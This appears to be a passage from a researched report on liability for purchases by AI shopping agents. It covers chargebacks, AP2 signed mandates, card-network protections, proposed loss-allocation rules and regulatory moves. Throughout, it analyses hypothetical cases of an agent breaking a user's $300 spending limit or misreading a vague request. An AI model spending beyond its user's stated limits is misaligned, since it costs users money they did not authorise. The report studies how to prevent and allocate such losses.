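Payment law doesn't usually split a purchase so that the user pays the $300 they were willing to spend and somebody else covers the remaining $180, though that may seem fair. The CFPB comment makes the cardholder liable for "the transaction(s)", and the court in *Towers* didn't ask how much of the fuel bill the pilot could have charged properly. Contract law doesn't split the purchase either. A user who keeps the headphones has to accept the whole purchase, and a user who isn't bound by the order has to give them back.

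The $180 overspend is mainly an issue between the user and the agent provider. If the user has to keep the headphones, they have spent $180 more than they allowed. The provider could argue that the user lost nothing because they received headphones worth $480, which is reasonable if the user can resell them at that price, but used headphones rarely sell for that much. If the user can return them for a 15% restocking fee, they lose only $72.

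Providers' terms can reduce the claim further. OpenAI's terms for American consumers, published in December 2024, offered its services "as is" and capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Under that cap, a free user could recover at most $100 of the $180. A subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover up to $240, which would cover the $180 but not the full $480.

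To recover anything, even an amount below the liability cap, the user must show that the provider broke a promise or a legal duty. American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. A provider that advertised an agent that "never exceeds your budget" would be easier to sue. Consumer law in the EU and the UK restricts unfair exclusions of liability, so a clause that is enforceable in the United States may fail there.

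### How a chargeback works

The user complains to the card issuer, which chooses a reason for the dispute from the card network's list and claims the money from the merchant's side. The merchant's processor then debits the merchant's account for the $480 and adds a fee, often $15 to $25. The merchant can accept the loss or send evidence. If the evidence doesn't persuade the issuer, either side can eventually take the case to the network, but the loser may pay several hundred dollars in further fees, which is a strong reason to give up on a $480 order.

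The existing grounds fit the headphone case badly.

| Ground | When it applies | The $480 order |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The cardholder didn't authorize the payment | Doubtful, since the user gave the agent the card |
| Not received | The goods never arrived | No, the shop delivered them |
| Not as described | The goods differ from the shop's description | No, they are what the agent ordered |
| Wrong amount | The shop charged more than the buyer accepted | No, the agent accepted $480 |
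| Refund not paid | The shop owes a refund and hasn't paid it | Only if the user returns them under the shop's policy |

No published dispute reason covers an agent that exceeded its instructions, so an angry user is likely to dispute the charge as fraud. If the issuer accepts that claim, the merchant may lose the payment for a sale that agency law would have upheld, unless a protection applies, such as the one for purchases authenticated with 3-D Secure.

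Users generally have 120 days to raise a fraud dispute under the Visa and Mastercard rules, and the merchant then has a few weeks to answer. Under American law, users have 60 days after the first statement showing a billing error to report it in writing. According to the CFPB comments, a user who misses that deadline still has the separate protection against unauthorized use.

Some of the evidence merchants use to contest fraud claims won't work for purchases made by agents. Under a Visa rule introduced in 2023, a merchant can defeat many fraud claims by showing two earlier undisputed purchases with the same card and matching details, at least one of which must be the internet address or the device. An agent in a data center has a different address and device from those in the user's earlier purchases, so an honest merchant may fail this test. Shop software companies have started to address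 this problem. Shopify, which runs online stores for other businesses, announced on November 25 that it would give merchants more evidence for chargebacks on agent orders, according to PYMNTS's *Shopify Gives Merchants Proof to Fight Agentic Order Chargebacks* (2026).

### Evidence from signed mandates

A merchant whose customer's agent used AP2 has stronger evidence. AP2 requires these checks when somebody relies on its records in a dispute:

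1. Verify the checkout mandate under the same rules the merchant applied at the time of sale.
2. Recompute the hash of the merchant's signed checkout from the checkout itself.
3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to this closed checkout mandate.
4. Verify the payment mandate under the processor's rules, using the checkout hash from the checkout mandate.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to this closed payment mandate.

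If everything matches, the records are evidence of what the user and each company saw. But they may be split among several companies. The merchant or the agent can supply the checkout records, while the payment records come from the agent, the credential provider, the processor or the network. The $300 limit is in the payment mandate, so the merchant's file may prove that the user approved these headphones but not the price. AP2 suggests that an automatic way to request the checkout mandate would be useful but doesn't define one. It also leaves open how long anyone must keep the records.

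The records could show that the credential provider released $480 despite a $300 limit. That would be good evidence of who made the mistake, but AP2 doesn't require the provider to cover the loss. The user or merchant would need a contract or law that does.

A merchant that sells to agents should keep:

- its signed checkout, every mandate it received and every receipt it issued;
- the public keys it used to check them, since a provider may later replace its keys;
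- the agent's signed request and the result of each check, with the time;
- the customer's login, any step-up check and proof of delivery;
- the return policy the agent saw, and any messages from the user.

Eighteen months is a sensible minimum for keeping records, because Visa allows some disputes about late delivery or services up to 540 days after payment. A merchant that might sue for the price of a large order has reason to keep its records of that order longer, since American law usually allows four years for claims over a sale of goods.

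### American Express's promise to cover agents' errors

American Express has gone further than the other networks by promising to protect cardholders when an agent gets a purchase wrong. Its *The next generation of commerce* sets out the conditions of this Agent Purchase Protection. The user needs a US card issued by American Express itself, and the agent must be registered and built with the company's developer kit. The agent must also have sent American Express a user-authenticated record of what the user wanted. If the purchase doesn't match that record, the user first has to start a return where possible. The protection then covers the full charge and other reasonable costs caused by the error, so the user could recover all $480 rather than $180.

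American Express may reject a claim when the user's request was subjective, such as for the "best" headphones. A $480 pair bought under a $300 limit would clearly qualify, as would a black pair when the record specified white. A $280 headset made for call centers would qualify only if the record excluded it.

The promise might not matter much for spending limits, because American Express can decline a $480 charge if it receives the $300 limit before the payment. The protection is more useful for errors in the product, which an issuer usually can't see when it approves a payment. The published terms don't specify whether American Express would absorb the cost or try to recover it from the merchant.

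In spring 2026, American Express still said it would offer the protection "in the future", with the list of registered agents and the full terms to follow. It also reserved the right to change the terms. A user should check that the protection is active for their card and agent before relying on it.

### The likely loser for each way of paying

Except where the table states otherwise, the agent exceeded a $300 limit that the shop never saw, and nobody hijacked it.

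| Payment method | Likely loser | Deciding fact |
|---|---|---|
| US credit card | User | The user gave the agent the card, and the shop had no reason for doubt |
| US credit card, shop knew the limit | Merchant | Proof that the limit reached the shop before it accepted the order |
| US credit card, hijacked agent | Issuer or merchant | Whether the chargeback rules let the issuer recover the money |
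| US debit card | User | The user furnished the means of access to the account |
| US debit card stolen by a thief | Bank or merchant, apart from the user's capped share | How soon the user reported the theft |
| Company bank transfer | Company | The bank followed a reasonable security procedure and any written limits |
| EU or UK card, user approved $480 | User, unless they cancel within 14 days | The user approved the exact amount |
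| EU or UK card, user absent | Unsettled | Whether the limit formed part of the user's consent to the issuer |
| American Express card, once the protection applies | American Express, at least at first | Whether it received an authenticated record with a limit it can check |

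## Proposals for who should bear the loss

Today's payment laws leave many losses from agents' mistakes with users. Lawyers, banks and scholars disagree about who ought to pay instead. Their ideas amount to five rules, which give different results in these three cases:

- **Broken limit:** The user tells the agent to spend at most $300, and it buys the $480 headphones. The shop never learns of the limit.
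- **Vague request:** The user asks for "good headphones for work", and the agent buys a $280 headset made for call centers.
- **Ignored mandate:** The agent orders the $480 pair from a shop that processes its own payments, and sends it a signed mandate with the $300 limit. The shop's software ignores the mandate, and the shop ships the headphones.

### The user pays

One proposal is that the user should bear the loss, because the user chose the agent, wrote its instructions and saved time by letting it shop. The user can also reduce the risk, for example by approving every purchase or using a card with a low limit. This rule would let shops treat sales as final. If users could get a refund whenever they blamed the agent, some would blame it for purchases they regretted.

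Large American banks come closest to this rule in their new terms on agents. Citi's terms also caution customers against using outside agents with its website and app, according to PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026). Banks also have a commercial reason to discourage agents. American lenders have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into accounts that pay more, according to Albu's *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (2026).

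The rule makes most sense for the vague request, because only the user knew what "good" meant. It is much less fair when the agent breaks a clear limit, since the user has already done what the rule is supposed to encourage. In the case of the ignored mandate, the user would pay for mistakes by two companies they could not supervise.

### The agent provider pays

A New York enforcement attorney said in November 2026 that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, PYMNTS reported. The attorney was speaking at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a bank-owned company that runs American payment systems. The provider can test the agent and use ordinary code to block any payment above $300. When it fixes a fault, every user gets the fix.

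Kolt suggests asking who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to compensate for it. The answer to both questions is often the provider. Kolt also quotes a warning that if liability were based on control, as it often is in agency law, companies could escape liability by controlling their agents less.

American courts have shown some willingness to consider whether the company that supplies an AI system is liable, as well as the business that uses it. Competition Policy International's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes a case against Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants. The court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software acted as an agent of the employers using it, which could make Workday directly liable. But that was an early ruling about hiring, and it doesn't establish who bears the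 loss when an agent makes an unauthorized purchase.

If an agent breaks a spending limit by buying $480 headphones that the user can return, the provider could cover the $72 restocking fee and the postage instead of the whole $480. Requiring a return where possible would also stop users from getting $480 headphones for $300.

A vague request is harder to deal with because buying the headset doesn't clearly exceed any instruction. A provider that had to pay for every disappointing choice would probably make its agent ask far more questions. In the case of the ignored mandate, the provider would pay because its agent ordered above the limit. The careless shop would keep the payment unless the provider could recover the money from it.

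Strict liability, under which a provider pays even if it took reasonable care, could also leave the market to a few large companies. Suppose agents exceed their spending limit on one in every 1,000 orders, by $180 each time. A provider handling a million orders a year would owe about $180,000, while one handling 10,000 would owe $1,800 on average. But if a faulty update made the smaller provider's agent overspend on 5,000 orders in one afternoon, it would owe $900,000. An open-source agent running on a user's own computer may have no provider to hold liable.

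Kolt worries about nearly the opposite effect. If the law expected more care from agents built for a particular field, OpenAI or Google might avoid building them and leave the work to companies with less money, whose agents might be less reliable. Both problems are smaller if providers are strictly liable only for breaking limits that software can check.

### The merchant pays if it skipped a check

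Under existing chargeback rules, a merchant can lose a payment if it can't prove that the cardholder authorized it. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, asks how a merchant could prove this when an agent started the payment. One option would be to protect merchants that check a signed mandate and make those that ignore one bear the loss.

This rule settles the case of the ignored mandate. The loss from the broken limit would need another rule, because the shop had nothing to check. So would the loss from the vague request, because a mandate might well have allowed the headset.

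The rule could be hard on small merchants. The checks take little computing time, but a shop has to install software, keep records and decide which formats to support. According to The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, all four global card networks have launched frameworks for agent purchases, and merchants have to choose between them before the industry settles on a standard. A shop that rents its checkout from a large platform may get the checks automatically, but a shop with its own website may have to pay a developer.

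If the rule applied only to merchants that had installed the software, it would reward those that hadn't. A deadline for installing it would solve this, provided small merchants could afford to meet it.

### The issuer or network pays

The issuer or network could compensate the user and recover the cost through its fees. American Express's promise to cover some agent errors follows this approach. If an issuer lost $480 on one in every 1,000 agent purchases, the average cost would be 48 cents per agent purchase. Agents recently accounted for about 0.4% of orders, so spreading the cost over all orders would add about a fifth of a cent to each.

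Users would get their money back quickly without having to work out which company had made the mistake. But the cost would grow as agents did more of the shopping, and people who never use agents would help pay for it through higher prices. The provider would also have little reason to improve its agent unless the network charged it for errors or threatened to remove it. Covering losses from vague requests would be especially expensive, since an issuer can't easily tell whether the agent misunderstood the user or the user changed their mind.

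### The party that could have prevented the loss most cheaply pays

Wagman proposes deciding in advance who bears each kind of loss, for example by asking who could prevent it at the lowest cost. The candidates include a user whose request was unclear, the agent provider, the merchant, any platform that ranked the products, and the company that carried out the payment.

When an agent exceeds its limit, the provider should usually bear the loss, because its software only has to compare two numbers. A shop that ignores the mandate could have made the same comparison just as easily, and it had the last chance to stop the order. That is a good reason to make the shop bear the loss, but making the provider share it would encourage both to check.

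The vague request is a hard case because the user could have added "for listening to music" and the agent could have asked what the headphones were for. If the user can return the headset cheaply, it seems reasonable for them to bear the small remaining cost. With a nonrefundable flight, the provider has less excuse for not asking, because one question would have taken little effort compared with the possible loss.

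Investigating who could have prevented each mistake would often cost more than the $180 in dispute, so the rule is more useful for writing fixed categories than for deciding individual claims. It can also place the loss on a small company that can't pay, so Kolt considers each party's resources as well as its ability to prevent harm.

| Rule | Broken limit | Vague request | Ignored mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
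| User pays | User | User | User |
| Provider pays when its agent exceeds instructions | Provider | Unclear | Provider |
| Merchant pays if it skipped a check | Not covered | Not covered | Merchant |
| Issuer or network pays | Issuer or network | Issuer or network, if it covers subjective complaints | Issuer or network, unless it recovers from the merchant |
| Cheapest preventer pays | Usually the provider | User or provider, depending on the purchase | Merchant, perhaps shared with the provider |

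Every rule except the first can protect a user whose agent broke a recorded limit, if the merchant rule applies only where there was something to check. They differ in which company pays. The rules differ more on the vague request, because only some of them would compensate the user at all.

### What chip cards show about shifting losses

Wagman cites the card industry's move to chips as a successful example of assigning losses in advance. The magnetic stripe on older cards held the same data for every purchase, so a thief could copy it to make a working counterfeit. A chip produces a new code for each payment, which makes a copied card much harder to use.

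Until October 2015, American card issuers generally bore the losses from counterfeit cards used in shops. Visa had announced four years earlier that this would change. From that month, if a thief used a counterfeit of a chip card at a shop without a chip reader, the loss fell on the merchant's processor, which normally passed it to the merchant. The issuer still bore the loss if it hadn't put a chip in the card, or if both the issuer and the merchant had upgraded to chip technology.

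Visa reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded to chip technology was 87% lower in March 2019 than in September 2015. This figure doesn't measure the effect of the liability rule alone, since it covers only merchants that had upgraded. Fraud also moved to remote payments. Federal Reserve estimates show that fraud on cards used in person fell from $3.7 billion in 2015 to $2.9 billion in 2016, while fraud on remote card payments rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion. Online shopping was growing anyway, so chips probably didn't cause the whole increase.

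The change was hard on some small merchants. In 2016, two Florida retailers sued the card networks, complaining that they had bought chip readers but still had to bear counterfeit losses while waiting for the industry to certify the equipment. Later that year, Visa barred issuers from passing on counterfeit losses of less than $25 and limited how many they could pass on for each account. Gas stations got until 2021 to upgrade their pumps. A deadline for merchants to start checking mandates could include similar protections, such as a minimum claim and no penalty for a merchant whose software supplier is late.

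The chip rule was easy to apply because the payment record showed whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal could read it. A similar rule could work for numerical limits on agents. If the agent's provider never sent the user's $300 limit, the provider would pay. If it sent the limit but the company responsible for checking it failed to do so, that company would pay. Under AP2, that company would often be the credential provider, because the merchant's mandate contains no price.

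No such record can show whether a call-center headset counts as "good headphones for work". If the rule covered vague requests, somebody would have to judge the agent's choice, which the chip rule never required. Agents could also avoid a rule limited to mandates by shopping through ordinary web pages, much as card thieves turned to online payments, so the rule would have to make providers responsible when agents break limits there too.

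### Whether the companies involved can write the rules

Wagman argues that private standards work well for identity and payment formats because every company gains from compatible systems, but poorly for liability because each company would prefer that someone else bear the loss. Companies' current terms support this view. Banks treat an agent's acts as the customer's own, and OpenAI's terms limit what a user can recover from it.

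The chip rule is a partial counterexample, since card networks imposed it without a new law. They could because both issuers and merchants' processors had to follow network rules. Visa has some power over agent providers that register with it, but not over an unregistered agent that types card details into a checkout page.

Companies can also divide losses among themselves by contract. According to Competition Policy International, lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz warn that such contracts don't bind consumers or regulators. A contract could therefore determine whether a shop or a provider ultimately pays, but legislators may still need to guarantee that the user is compensated.

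### Insurance for agents' mistakes

Wagman expects clear rules to create a market for insurance, because insurers can price a risk once they know who bears it. Businesses can already buy some cover for AI errors. In 2025, Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's of London insurance market that cover businesses if they are sued over failures of their AI tools. Some insurers have become more cautious, and since January 2026, standard policy wording from Verisk, an American insurance data company, has let them exclude claims about generative AI from general business cover.

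No insurer appears to have published a policy for shoppers whose agents overspend. A user probably wouldn't buy one to protect against losing $180, so insurance bought by providers seems more practical. It could answer part of the objection that strict liability would drive out small companies, since a start-up could pay a premium instead of keeping $900,000 in reserve for a faulty update. But one fault in a widely used model could affect agents from many providers on the same day, so an insurer would need to limit its total exposure. It might also require providers to enforce spending limits in ordinary code.

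### What banks, regulators and legislators had proposed

In September 2026, a group of six banks, including NatWest, Bank of America and Capital One, published principles for purchases by agents. They called for an auditable record from the customer's instructions to the agent through to the payment's outcome, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026). Such a record would show who broke a $300 limit, but somebody would still have to decide who bears the loss. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, pointed out that financial technology and payment companies were already moving ahead without waiting for the banks.

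Albu reports that Bank of America is restricting agents' access to consumer deposits while it develops procedures for deciding who is ultimately liable, and that it wants a person to approve money leaving an account. Requiring approval would prevent some losses, but it would also prevent an agent from completing a payment while its user is away.

American legislators have mostly asked questions. In June, Representative Bill Foster asked whether the law was ready for payments that go wrong because of an agent, according to the Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026). Lawmakers discussed agents that move money again at a hearing on September 2, covered in PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* (2026). No federal bill dividing these losses appears to have followed by early December.

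States have been somewhat more active. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops people and companies from defending a lawsuit by blaming the AI for acting on its own, whether they built the system, altered it or only used it. The law doesn't settle whether the user, the provider or the shop should bear the loss. New York's acting financial regulator, Kaitlin Asrow, said in June that the state wanted to maintain long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows (Pizzolato, 2026, *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce*). That aim would be hard to reconcile with making users bear the loss from every agent's mistake.

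A 2026 British Treasury consultation on payment services covered payments by agents. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, describes a plan to move many detailed requirements into the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority, the financial regulator, which could make them easier to update. David Tilbury, a lawyer at the firm, says there is still no guidance on who is liable when an agent orders too much or misinterprets an instruction. The banking trade body UK Finance (2025) asked regulators for clarity but warned against adding rules too early. Some delay would let regulators learn which mistakes are common, though users would bear many of the losses in the meantime.

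Banks and payment companies in Asia have formed a working group on the subject, with HSBC as its founding member. In finews.asia's *Banks Race to Set Rules for AI Payments*, Camilla Bullock, head of the Emerging Payments Association Asia, says agents are already making transactions across the region without adequate rules on liability, identity and fraud. No major consumer group seems to have published its own formula for dividing the losses.

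By December 2026, European Union members must implement a new law on compensation for defective products, including software. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2026), the law treats AI systems as products and makes defects easier to prove, but doesn't cover purely financial losses such as money lost through a payment error. A user whose agent overspent by $180 therefore couldn't use the law, although a user injured by defective headphones could. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over harm caused by AI.
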